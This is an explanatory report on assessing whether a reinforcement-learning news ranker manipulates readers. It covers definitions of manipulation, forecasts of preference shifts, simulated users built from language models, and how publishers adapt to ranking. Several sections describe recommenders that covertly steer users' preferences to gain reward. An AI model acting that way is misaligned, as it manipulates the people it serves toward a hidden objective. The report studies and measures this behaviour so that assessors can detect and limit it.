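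| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

The flaw in initial reward is the least obvious, because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he becomes miserable.

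Their own proposal, ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability), sets two conditions. Every possible version of the person must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other policy that meets this first condition may be better for one version and worse for none. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, because his natural self objects to even one conspiracy theory. The test adds up ratings over the whole policy, so the app could still show Nora some political articles she disliked at sign-up, as long as the sport and food articles made up for them and no later version of her rated the whole feed below an empty screen.

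A better formula might not help, as another example shows. Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge then, but once she has exercised, she wishes the trainer would always nudge her. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same ratings and transitions as Bob, so a formula that uses only those must treat the two alike, even though many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories.

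One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as whether the system told the truth. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this but doubt that engineers could capture every relevant detail in practice. The objection gives assessors a reason to examine how a change came about as well as its result.

These examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail on a real feed. They also depend on the ratings chosen. If natural Bob rated his first conspiracy theory at −10,000, converting him would not raise the total rating within 30 days. Adding up the ratings of different versions of Bob assumes that they use the same scale, which is disputed.

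Kanwal and Tran consider ParetoUD too cautious to be useful. They go slightly too far in saying that inaction always satisfies it, since the second condition rejects inaction if another policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none. Their broader point is that influence is normal and that designers should set limits on it. They propose several, including these three:

- The person, looking back at the end of the period, does not regret the outcome by more than a set amount.
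- The person's preferences stay within a set distance of where a baseline policy would have taken them, both at each step and in total.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences do not grow.

The first limit alone would allow Bob's conversion, because it relies on Bob's judgment after he has been converted. The other two limits would have to rule it out. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline for others to choose, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

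### Four marks of manipulation

An assessor who asks only whether the system manipulated Nora may still have to choose a standard, because definitions of manipulation differ. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues found no agreed definition and described four features that definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

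The assessor can use causal influence diagrams to look for an incentive, but a system may never learn to act on it. The intent criterion is meant to identify systems that do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same idea to interpret the law's phrase "purposefully manipulative", because it distinguishes systematic patterns from accidents. If intent were not required, a ranker that showed Nora a harmful article during random exploration could count as manipulating her.

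The concept of intent is hard to apply to a trained policy. One of the definitions that Carroll, Chan and colleagues review is modelled on criminal law and has four conditions. The news app's ranker could meet three of them, because it has other articles to show, it can detect a rise in Nora's political clicks, and the rise increases its reward. The fourth condition is that the system foresees the result. Many deep RL policies contain no explicit prediction of how a reader will change. They may store only an estimate of the total reward that follows each list of articles, and it is hard to tell whether the network's weights also encode a prediction that Nora will become more political.

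Under another definition, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. Applying this definition doesn't require examining the system's internals. One test is to retrain the ranker on simulated readers whose interests never change. Strictly, though, a different policy would show that the training process responds to the opportunity to change readers' interests, since the finished policy stays the same until engineers retrain it. The assessor can report this result without using the word "intent".

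Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which people know about and accept, and from coercion, which they know about but do not accept. Nora probably knows that the app picks articles for her, but not that it picks them to bring her back over 30 days. It is unclear whether that is covert enough to count as manipulation, and asking her whether the app changed her views could prompt her to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. A notice explaining the 30-day reward would make the influence less covert, but the app could still show Nora the same articles.

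Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying it requires both a baseline and a measure of "better off", so the assessor faces the original problem again. But if harm is dropped from the definition of manipulation, the definition could include an RL system that orders maths exercises, which influences students' beliefs by design and would be useless if it didn't. Harm can also occur without manipulation, since the app's present click predictor could make Nora anxious with no incentive to do so.

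### When every reader is content

The standards so far concern individual readers. Relations between groups, agreement on basic facts and the variety of sources also matter to a society, and all three can get worse while each reader is satisfied.

Suppose 1,000 readers each follow 5 news outlets and between them cover 50. Under a new ranker, they all follow the same 8 of those outlets. Each reader now has more variety, but 42 outlets have lost their audience. Kanwal and Tran cite a similar real case, in which generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse.

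Agreement on facts can break down without anyone believing anything false. After a demonstration, the app might show half its readers accurate reports about injured police officers and the other half accurate ones about injured demonstrators. Each half would be well informed about its own part of the story and might think the other half was lying. Measuring each reader's factual errors against a limit would not reveal this. The assessor would have to ask both halves about the same events.

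Hostility is different because some of the harm falls on people other than the reader. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what people wanted to see, attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Nora may enjoy articles that ridicule her cousin's party, but her satisfaction doesn't reflect how they affect her cousin, who might not use the app.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their set-up could be extended to collective change by letting θ stand for the combined preferences of a whole society. The difficulty with Bob would return, however, because a feed could also change the preferences of the society whose approval it needs. The assessor therefore needs separate measures of collective change, which cannot be obtained by averaging readers' answers about themselves.

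### Who decides which opinions are good

A liberal would object to much of this, on the grounds that it is Nora's business whether she moves left, moves right or gives up on politics, and a news company has no right to judge the result. Carroll, Chan and colleagues themselves expect attempts to define harmful shifts in beliefs to be "politically fraught". They add that baselines which look neutral can hide a value judgement, since people might become more partisan even without the recommender. The objection also applies to collective standards. A campaign for civil rights can increase hostility between groups for years, and an assessor who treated all hostility as harm would count the campaign as harmful.

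A common reply is to judge how a change came about rather than which opinion resulted. People accept an election result, whoever won, because officials counted the votes properly. Nora's log could show either of two ways she reached the same opinions and the same party card by the end of the year. In the first, she followed the council's budget after moving house, could see why the app suggested each article, and turned politics down for a month in the summer. In the second, she hid political articles several times, and the ranker kept returning them under headlines that looked like sport. Under this procedural standard, only the second change counts as harm, and the assessor doesn't need a view on the party.

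The assessor can check whether reviewers are judging the procedure by giving some of them the same log with the parties swapped. If the verdicts change, the reviewers were judging the opinions instead.

Procedural standards still require judgement, for instance about when a headline misleads or how easy it should be for users to see less of a topic. Kanwal and Tran apply their limit on error only to factual beliefs, not to moral disagreements, but in politics people often disagree about what the facts are. Even so, procedural standards leave the assessor less to decide than a list of good opinions would, and that is probably the most a private company can justify deciding.

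A procedure that is fair to each reader also does not prevent collective harm. A million people could each steer their own feed freely and still end up with no facts in common. The news app therefore needs limits on losses that people of any party would recognise, such as a fall in how many of the week's main events readers on both sides know about, or in how many outlets still have an audience. Carroll, Chan and colleagues recommend outside audits and more democratic control of AI systems. The news app could apply that advice by having readers and editors with different politics agree on the limits before anyone sees a forecast.

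## Forecasting how users' preferences would shift

Before a new ranker launches, the assessor has to use the old ranker's logs to estimate how the new one would shift users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), but they tested it only on simulated users.

### From logged clicks to a forecast

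Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences by a list of numbers, u, and each item by a list of the same length, x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the item's value to the user, written x·u. They call this value engagement, although, unlike a click, it never appears in a log. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Collect logs of the lists each user saw and the item the user chose from each.
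2. Assume a choice rule, which gives the probability of each choice for a given list and given preferences.
3. Train a neural network to read a user's past lists and choices and estimate the user's preferences at the next step. The logs contain no preferences to check the estimate against, so the choice rule turns it into a predicted choice. Training then makes the choices that users really made more probable.
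4. Take one user's history, estimate the preferences, let the new policy pick a list, and draw a choice from the predicted probabilities.
5. Add this list and choice to the history and repeat until the end of the forecast period. Simulate many such futures and average them.
6. Compare the forecast with "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that the assessor has some reason to trust.

The choice rule in their test makes the probability of choosing an item proportional to

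(the item's share of the list) × e^(β x·u)

The number β sets how consistently people act on their preferences. Suppose a list holds one article on politics, worth 0.8 to a reader, and one on sport, worth 0.3. The reader picks politics 62% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 4. If the share of politics in a reader's choices rises from 62% to 88%, the reader may have come to like politics much more, or may be acting more consistently on the same preferences.

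Clicks alone cannot separate these explanations, so the method has to assume a rule for how users choose. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a moderately wrong rule, its estimates stayed close to those of an exact calculation, but a more inaccurate rule made them worse. Wrong rules also predicted users' choices less well, so engineers can compare several rules on real logs and keep the one that predicts best.

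The old ranker may already have changed existing readers' preferences, and a forecast that starts from today's preferences would miss that change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to simulate what would have happened if another policy had been used from the first visit. These reconstructions were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

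### Measuring the distance from a safe shift

Let xₜ be the item a user chooses at step t under the new policy, uₜ the user's preferences under that policy, and vₜ the preferences the same user would have had under a safe shift. The distance between the two is the expected total

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

Suppose the new ranker leaves a reader with an interest of 0.3 in local news and 0.8 in political quarrels, while the safe shift would have led to 0.6 and 0.4. Each quarrel story the reader chooses adds 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 to D, and each local story adds 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If the reader chooses three quarrel stories and four local ones, D is zero, even though the reader's preferences are quite different from the safe ones. D measures how much better the chosen items suit the reader's new preferences than they suit the safe ones, so the assessor should also look at the preferences themselves.

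Carroll and colleagues tried two safe shifts. The first, which they called very crude, keeps users at their initial preferences. The second is the "natural" shift, meaning how preferences would move if people could see all the available content and take it in. No such people exist, so they approximated them with users of a recommender that shows random lists, which at least takes the choice of content away from the policy. A large distance from both shifts is a reason to investigate, but it does not show harm.

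### The simulated test

Hand-written simulated users stood in for real people. Their preferences and the items were both directions on a circle. Slides for a talk by Carroll and colleagues illustrate such a range of preferences with sensationalised news at one end and dry journalism at the other. Users' preferences started near 130 degrees. At each step, users tended to move towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, and they expected future lists to resemble whatever was most common in the current one. They chose items more consistently when their preferences were near 80 degrees, and most consistently near 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more reward by moving them to 270.

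The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users. The first column of figures shows engagement judged by users' preferences at the time. The next two show the same choices judged by users' initial preferences and by their natural preferences. The combined score is the sum of all three, with small differences from rounding.

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Combined score |
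|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic policy by driving users to one region of the circle. The items these users eventually chose had no value according to their initial preferences. The myopic policy moved users in the same direction, but less far. Users shown random lists drifted towards the other peak.

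The penalised systems maximised the combined score instead of engagement. Apart from scale, this is the same as maximising engagement minus a third of each distance. RL trained in this way kept users much closer to both safe shifts, but its combined score was high partly because it was the only RL system trained to raise that score. The penalty reduced RL's engagement by about 30%, to below even that of the ordinary myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would probably matter to the owner of a news app.

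These figures come from systems trained directly on the hand-written users and scored with full knowledge of them. A company has neither hand-written users nor full knowledge of its real ones, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the work with a user model learned from 10,000 logged trajectories of ten steps each (7,500 for training and the rest for checking). The next table compares each RL system's true combined score with the learned model's estimate.

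| RL system | Trained on | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | Hand-written users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| With penalty | Hand-written users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Without penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model correctly ranked the penalised systems higher, and a system trained entirely on the learned model worked almost as well on the users themselves. But the model overestimated the unpenalised systems' scores by 2.58 and 3.81 points. The true gap between RL and the myopic policy was only 3.36 points, so errors of this size could hide a difference like the one the news app's assessor is looking for. The errors were also largest for the system that changed its users most. Judged by natural preferences, that system's true score was −1.83, but the learned model's estimate was 1.48.

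The test was also easier than a real forecast. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which RL would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the result does not show how common such settings are. The method was given the form of the rule that determined users' choices. Users had to pick something from every list, whereas a news reader can close the app. During training, the recommenders received exact estimates of users' preferences, which no company could supply.

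The logs were unusually informative too. In half of the trajectories, each list came at random from a set that covered the whole circle. In the other half, most lists were an even mixture of everything. The news app's click predictor has presumably never shown readers such a range of lists, so its logs will not cover some of the new ranker's lists. Even if each new list has a 95% chance of resembling one in the logs, the chance that all 30 daily lists in a month do is only 21%.

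### Myopic systems that move preferences anyway

The myopic policy in this test changed its users' preferences even though it wasn't optimizing for that, and simpler models help to explain why. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item, μ, can be any number. The user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click moves μ by a small fixed amount in one direction, and ignoring the item moves it by the same amount in the other.

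Suppose a click raises a user's interest in an item by 0.01, and a showing without a click lowers it by 0.01. At an interest of 0, the user clicks half the time, so the average change is zero. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises the interest by about 0.005 on average. At −1, each showing lowers it by the same amount on average. A slight initial liking or dislike therefore tends to grow, and to grow faster as it gets stronger.

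Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. The user's interests drifted fastest under a recommender that had information on which items would gain most from repetition and always showed those, which also maximised clicks in the long run. Drift was next fastest under a greedy recommender with access to the user's current interests, followed by two bandit algorithms, and was slowest with random lists. Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five.

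Exploring by adding noise to the greedy recommender's scores slowed the drift when there was a lot of noise, but a little noise sped it up by uncovering items that captured the user's interest faster. A growing supply of items worked better. When as many new items arrived at each step as the recommender showed, the random and bandit recommenders stopped pushing interests ever further, but the greedy one kept doing so. News apps may get only part of this benefit, because an "item" in this model can be a whole category as well as an article, and an app gets new articles every hour but hardly any new topics.

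Influence can also go unnoticed in a system that predicts well. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) studied a bandit algorithm that assumes the user's preferences are fixed, when they actually move a little towards each item shown. They proved that the algorithm's estimate and the user's preferences can settle only where the two are equal. Once they settle, measured prediction accuracy would be high even though the algorithm had helped to create the preferences it predicts.

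Users' final preferences depend on how much the algorithm explores. It chooses each item with a probability proportional to e^(a × estimated value), so lists are random when a = 0, and a large a means showing the apparent favourite almost every time. In an example with three items and three users, all users ended up with the same preferences when a was 7. When a was 8, they ended up with different preferences depending on where they had started. A small change in one setting can therefore determine whether a feed makes its users more alike or drives them apart. In this model, more exploration prevents users from diverging, but only by erasing their initial differences.

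The result also shows a weakness in the random-recommender baseline, which depends on the newsroom's output as well as the reader. When Lankireddy and colleagues set a to 0, the user's preferences moved to the average of all available items. If the news app's editors doubled their political coverage, random lists would contain more politics and the "natural" reader would become more political.

When the bandit serves several users, it learns partly from shared data, so users influence one another through its recommendations, and frequent users have more influence. A few people who read 50 articles a day in the news app could shift what occasional readers see and come to like.

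Both models assume that exposure changes preferences, so neither is evidence that it changes real readers' preferences. The current ranker may also be shifting its readers' preferences, so the forecast should simulate the same readers under the current ranker, the new one and random lists.

### Simulated readers built from language models

A language model can simulate a reader who does not appear in the logs. Engineers give it a persona, such as a 45-year-old teacher who follows local sport, show it a list of articles and ask which it would open. It will answer even for lists that the old ranker never showed. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how closely these answers match what people do.

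In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) used records of people shopping online to test how well language models predict a shopper's next action. GPT-4.1 predicted the exact action 21.5% of the time when prompted with a persona and 22.1% without one. A small open model trained on human sessions reached 52.9%. Its training included predicting the page that follows each action and explaining why the person's choice was better than plausible alternatives. The trained model averaged 5.1 pages per session, close to the 5.3 for people, even though it got almost half of the individual actions wrong.

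GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of human behaviour and found that larger models simulated people better, but even the best had limited ability. The models had more trouble simulating specific demographic groups, and the usual training to make them helpful and harmless made them worse at simulating diverse opinions.

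*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), a study of a simulated technology forum, notes that language models tend towards politeness and consensus. Simulated readers based on these models could therefore make a news feed that promotes quarrels look safer than it is. *ThreadBench* (2026) compared simulated discussions with 9,817 real Reddit threads and found that existing simulators still produced substantially different discussions, although a new method came closer.

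Training on real comments does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested small models on predicting how particular users would comment in English, German and Luxembourgish. Where training data for a language was scarce, further training made the comments more realistic in length and syntax but less faithful in content. It also made written biographies of the users unnecessary, because the models could infer the relevant information from past behaviour. The news app has plenty of data on its users' past behaviour, which is probably a better starting point than invented teachers.

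A more basic problem arises when engineers use these simulated readers to compare two feeds. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model fills in whatever its persona leaves out, based on everything it has been shown so far, including the feed being tested. If the teacher receives a feed full of politics, the model may infer that this teacher was always interested in politics, while the teacher with the old feed remains an ordinary sports fan. The two started with the same description but are now different people, and the comparison wrongly counts that difference as an effect of the feed.

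Let L be the persona, A the feed, and X everything about the person that the persona leaves out. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of people, so a randomised experiment averages responses over P(X | L) for both feeds. The language model in effect averages over P(X | A, L), which can change with the feed. This is especially damaging for forecasts of preference shifts, because someone whose preferences were different all along looks exactly like someone whose preferences the feed changed.

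Lin and colleagues propose a test for this. After the simulated month, the engineers ask about something the feed cannot have changed, such as whether the person voted in an election held before it began. The test statistic is

TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer | new feed) − P(answer | old feed)|

which adds up the differences over all possible answers. If 75% of the simulated readers with the new feed say they voted, compared with 60% of those with the old one, the value is 0.15. It should be zero apart from sampling noise, which the engineers can measure by comparing two batches that had the same feed.

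Lin and colleagues found such differences in several major families of language models. They reduced the bias by adding the missing facts to the persona and using the same facts for both feeds. This worked when the facts were directly relevant to the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant facts gave inconsistent results and sometimes made the bias worse. For the news app, prior interest in politics would be a better addition than the teacher's favourite food. A stronger language model may not remove the problem, since it might predict more accurately what kind of person reads a given feed.

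None of these studies validates a simulated change in preferences over months. Bougie and colleagues worked with sessions of a few dozen steps and say that simulating news reading and social media feeds may require additional components, such as a lasting memory. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) raises the concern that simulated users may produce convincing output without reproducing the processes that drive real engagement. A convincing account of how a simulated reader became angry over 30 days is therefore not evidence that real readers would do the same.

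### Checks on a user model

Engineers can check a user model in much the same way whether they write it by hand, learn it from logs or build it from a language model. The model should first predict behaviour it has not seen. Engineers can train it on data up to June and test it on July, since a random split would let it use a reader's later clicks to predict earlier ones. They should also test a model in which preferences never change. If that model predicts July's clicks equally well, the logs do not support the forecast of a shift, however accurate both models are.

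A model that predicts well under the old ranker may not do so under a new one, so it should also reproduce the effect of a past change. Suppose the app altered its ranker in March. The engineers train the model on data up to February, simulate readers under both versions, and compare the predicted difference with the actual one. If the app ran the March change as a randomised test, the ranker's effect is much easier to isolate, because news events affected both groups.

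Several groups have compared simulated users with past A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product. Łajewska (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built personas from real behaviour and used them to predict the results of 40 tests on clicks and subscriptions. Bougie and colleagues' simulator ranked the competing versions in 55 tests from a food platform more accurately than earlier simulators did. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, also with 55 tests.

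Someone guessing at random would get the direction right in at least 26 of 40 tests about 4% of the time. A small news app may have only three or four past changes to test against, so luck is harder to rule out. A ranking score also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A simulator that predicted every effect at a tenth of its real size could still rank them perfectly, but it would be useless for judging whether a shift is large enough to matter. And if the past tests measured clicks over two weeks, they are weak evidence about preferences after three months.

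The standard should be higher if the engineers also want to train the ranker on the simulated readers. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) notes that the requirements for a simulator depend on whether it is used for training or evaluation. For example, Carroll and colleagues' learned model overrated the unpenalised RL system more when that system had trained on the model, perhaps because the system had learned to exploit the model's errors.

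Finally, the engineers should vary the assumed preference dynamics, meaning the rule by which exposure changes what people want. The table lists some candidates.

| Assumption | What more politics in the feed would do |
|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | Nothing |
| Reinforcement, as in Jiang and colleagues | Raise the interest of people who click and lower that of people who do not |
| Attraction, as in Lankireddy and colleagues | Draw everyone towards politics |
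| Backlash, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans | Harden readers who see the other side's articles |
| Fatigue | Lower interest until the reader has had a break |

Data from a short period can fit rules for preference change that give very different long-term forecasts. In one rule that Jiang and colleagues analysed, a user's interest in an item changes from μ to (1 + k)μ + b each time the item is shown. With invented values of 0.05 for b and 0.2 for the initial interest, if k is −0.1, the interest is 0.23 after one showing and eventually levels off near 0.5. If k is 0.1, it is 0.27 after one showing and 11.7 after thirty. Noisy clicks from the first few days might not distinguish between the two.

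The engineers can discard any rule that fails the checks on held-out behaviour and past changes, then run the forecast under all the others. They can also use the remaining rules to interpret the earlier test, in which they varied how strongly simulated readers respond until the policy began to give up visits in order to change those readers. Suppose the policy starts doing this once each article raises a reader's later click probability by 0.004, and the remaining rules imply values between 0.001 and 0.006. The forecast then leaves open whether the ranker would gain by changing its readers. The assessor should report the whole range, because reporting only the midpoint of 0.0035, which is below the threshold, would wrongly suggest that the app is safe.

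## Forecasting effects on what gets published and discussed

Publishers watch what the app shows and adjust what they publish, but the forecast of preference shifts assumed that the supply of articles does not react to the ranker. If political quarrels gain views and court reports lose them, newspapers may reassign their reporters, and a small outlet that specialises in court reports may leave the app or close. Readers post angry comments about a quarrel, other readers reply, and newspapers then report on the argument in the comments. Rival apps also train their own rankers to compete for the same people's time. Public discussion could change in all these ways even if no reader changes their mind.

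### Ranking as a selection environment

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers focus on whether a ranked feed changes its readers and neglect how it changes the messages available to everyone. Ranking helps some messages spread. People who post copy those messages and stop writing the ones that don't spread, so the supply gradually changes without anyone having to plan it. Clementson calls this a selection environment, a term from evolutionary biology.

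The argument would explain how experiments can find no effect on beliefs while public discussion changes. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later one on X found that some opinions shifted. Both compared people who had different feeds at the same time. Suppose that over two years, ranking raises the number of quarrels in every 100 published articles from 5 to 10. Both groups in an experiment would draw on the same larger stock of quarrels, so comparing them would miss most of the change. But a null result would be just as likely if the supply had not changed.

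There is good evidence from audits that ranked feeds favour some kinds of message, and from a large experiment that attention makes some people post more. It is less certain that attention changes what they post. The evidence that such changes add up across a platform over years comes mainly from case histories, models and simulations.

### A model of creators competing for readers

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who each make one item and compete to have a platform show it. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, Q, and an amount of tricks, G, such as a sensational headline or an insult. In the simplest version,

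engagement = Q + G

cost to the creator = Q + cG

benefit to the reader = b + Q − G/t

Tricks take less effort than quality, so c is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of an item that took no effort is b, and the reader's tolerance for tricks is t. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those with a benefit of at least zero, because readers would refuse the rest. The creator of that item earns 1.

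Immorlica and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy. If a creator always made the same effort, a rival could win by doing slightly more, so in equilibrium creators vary their effort at random. They add tricks until any more would make readers refuse the item. Beyond that point, they add quality only so that readers will accept more tricks. The model therefore predicts that higher-quality items will also contain more tricks.

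The table gives the averages for two creators and identical readers when b and t are both 1.

| What the platform ranks by | Quality read | Benefit to reader | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tricks free (c = 0) | 0.67 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Engagement, c = 0.1 | 0.52 | Almost 0 | 2.03 |
| Engagement, c = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.19 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

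When tricks take creators no effort, ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality, but the tricks cancel out all the benefit. Readers would be better off with random recommendations, even though creators would then make no effort. Immorlica and colleagues proved that this holds whenever readers are identical and b is above zero. In a variant of the model with two kinds of reader, either engagement ranking or random recommendations can be better for readers.

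Making tricks take more effort lowers quality, because creators put effort into them that would have gone into reporting. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula could help, since creators would no longer waste effort working it out. Even if the news app's owner published its 30-day reward, a newspaper would struggle to work out how an article scores, because it can see how often people open the article but not whether it brought them back three weeks later.

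The table suggests that a platform's owner gains from ranking by engagement, but this can change when readers differ widely in their tolerance. Each creator then aims at one group, can win only a few readers and invests little, so ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

The model assumes that creators know the formula and that readers can judge an item before they open it. The second assumption is questionable because clickbait works by misleading people about what they will get. The empirical check is also weak. In Milli and colleagues' survey of 1,730 Twitter users, tweets with angrier authors tended to have more likes (the correlation was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). Immorlica and colleagues treat anger as a trick and likes as a sign of quality, but likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only show that anger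 attracts likes.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) models how creators choose what their content is about. In this model, a platform that explores a lot encourages creators to make things with broad appeal, while one that explores little encourages them to specialise. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) instead models how often creators choose to publish. There, a recommender that optimises only for users' satisfaction can discourage creators from producing, which eventually hurts users too. Adding a survey term to the news app's reward might therefore please readers but drive away some of the app's suppliers.

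*CHASE* (2026) simulates repeated adaptation instead of an equilibrium. Across 20 rounds, language models rewrote documents to get a higher ranking from another language model. The ranking model did not change, but the features it rewarded became a poorer guide to quality, as judged by a separate model. The size of the effect varied considerably between the six subject areas, and the simulation concerns AI search rather than feeds.

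### How creators and publishers have reacted

The best experimental evidence comes from Twitter. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2024) analyses a test with 4.9 million users in which the company raised the ranking scores of some users' tweets for two weeks. Each extra like, retweet or reply led the average author to spend about 8.4 seconds more on the platform over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, the increase was more than two minutes, roughly 19 times the median. Authors also wrote more tweets. Most people barely react, but a ranker could still change what gets published through the few who react strongly. If the news app forecasts the response of an average contributor, it will miss these few.

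The experiment measured how much people posted, but not what they posted. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite two studies of how recognition affects what people post, with opposite results. Reddit users who received an award later posted things similar to what had won it, whereas people on an image-sharing site did the opposite. *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews evidence that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes whether or not they are accurate, and that sharing such posts can become a habit. If so, people might keep sharing them for some time after a platform stopped rewarding it.

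Facebook's best-known ranking change came in 2018, when it began to favour "meaningful social interactions". *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* recounts that negative political messaging increased in Poland, and that Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, warned that year that the change was boosting junk and divisive content. Researchers later found that the posts of many local Republican parties had benefited. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Meta called that finding "implausible", and one of the researchers acknowledged that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

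*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) covers a longer period, using 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 by a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. About 18% of what these users could have seen was political. The political share rose sharply after the 2018 change, mainly because the number of non-political posts fell. The midterm elections that year would not by themselves explain that fall. Zaman and colleagues describe it as a loss of visibility, but their data show what pages published, not what appeared in people's feeds. Some hobby and entertainment pages may have stopped posting after losing their audience, though others could have moved to Instagram or closed for unrelated reasons.

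Studies of payments to creators provide clearer evidence, although paying creators differently is not the same as ranking them differently. A Chinese web portal began to share advertising revenue with bloggers in 2007. *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* analyses 4.4 million posts and finds that popular content on participants' blogs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to other blogs. About half of the rise came from a shift towards the stock market, celebrities and salacious stories. Abou El-Komboz found that creators who lost access to a platform's partner programme uploaded less often, and that their content became worse and less varied.

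X has repeatedly had to change how it pays creators. It once paid for engagement, including replies, and Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that about half of all reply spam came from people gaming the scheme in Telegram groups. X then switched to paying for views by premium users in their home feeds, as PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers $1M for top article* reports. In April 2026 it cut payments for clickbait, which its own programme had helped to make profitable, according to TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026). By August it had announced that it would end revenue sharing and reward original content instead (Renascence's *X Scraps Ad Revenue Sharing for 'Original Content Rewards'*, 2026). If the news app pays its suppliers by the view, it should expect them to adapt just as readily.

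Newsrooms also adapt to social media. In an older survey covering 1,025 newsrooms in the United States and Canada, almost all local, 41% of journalists said their newsroom had made major changes to how it produced news because of social media, and 15% said it had made none. These figures, from Columbia Journalism Review's *The Platform Press at the Heart of Journalism*, do not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having a new place to publish.

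### Simulating a whole network

Most of this evidence follows creators one at a time, so it cannot show how creators affect each other. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated an entire small network. They gave each of 500 language-model agents the age, income, party and interests of a real participant in an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, an agent could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Its timeline held five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

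Across five runs, about 92% of follows were between agents in the same political camp. The most-followed tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11 on average and almost zero in one run.

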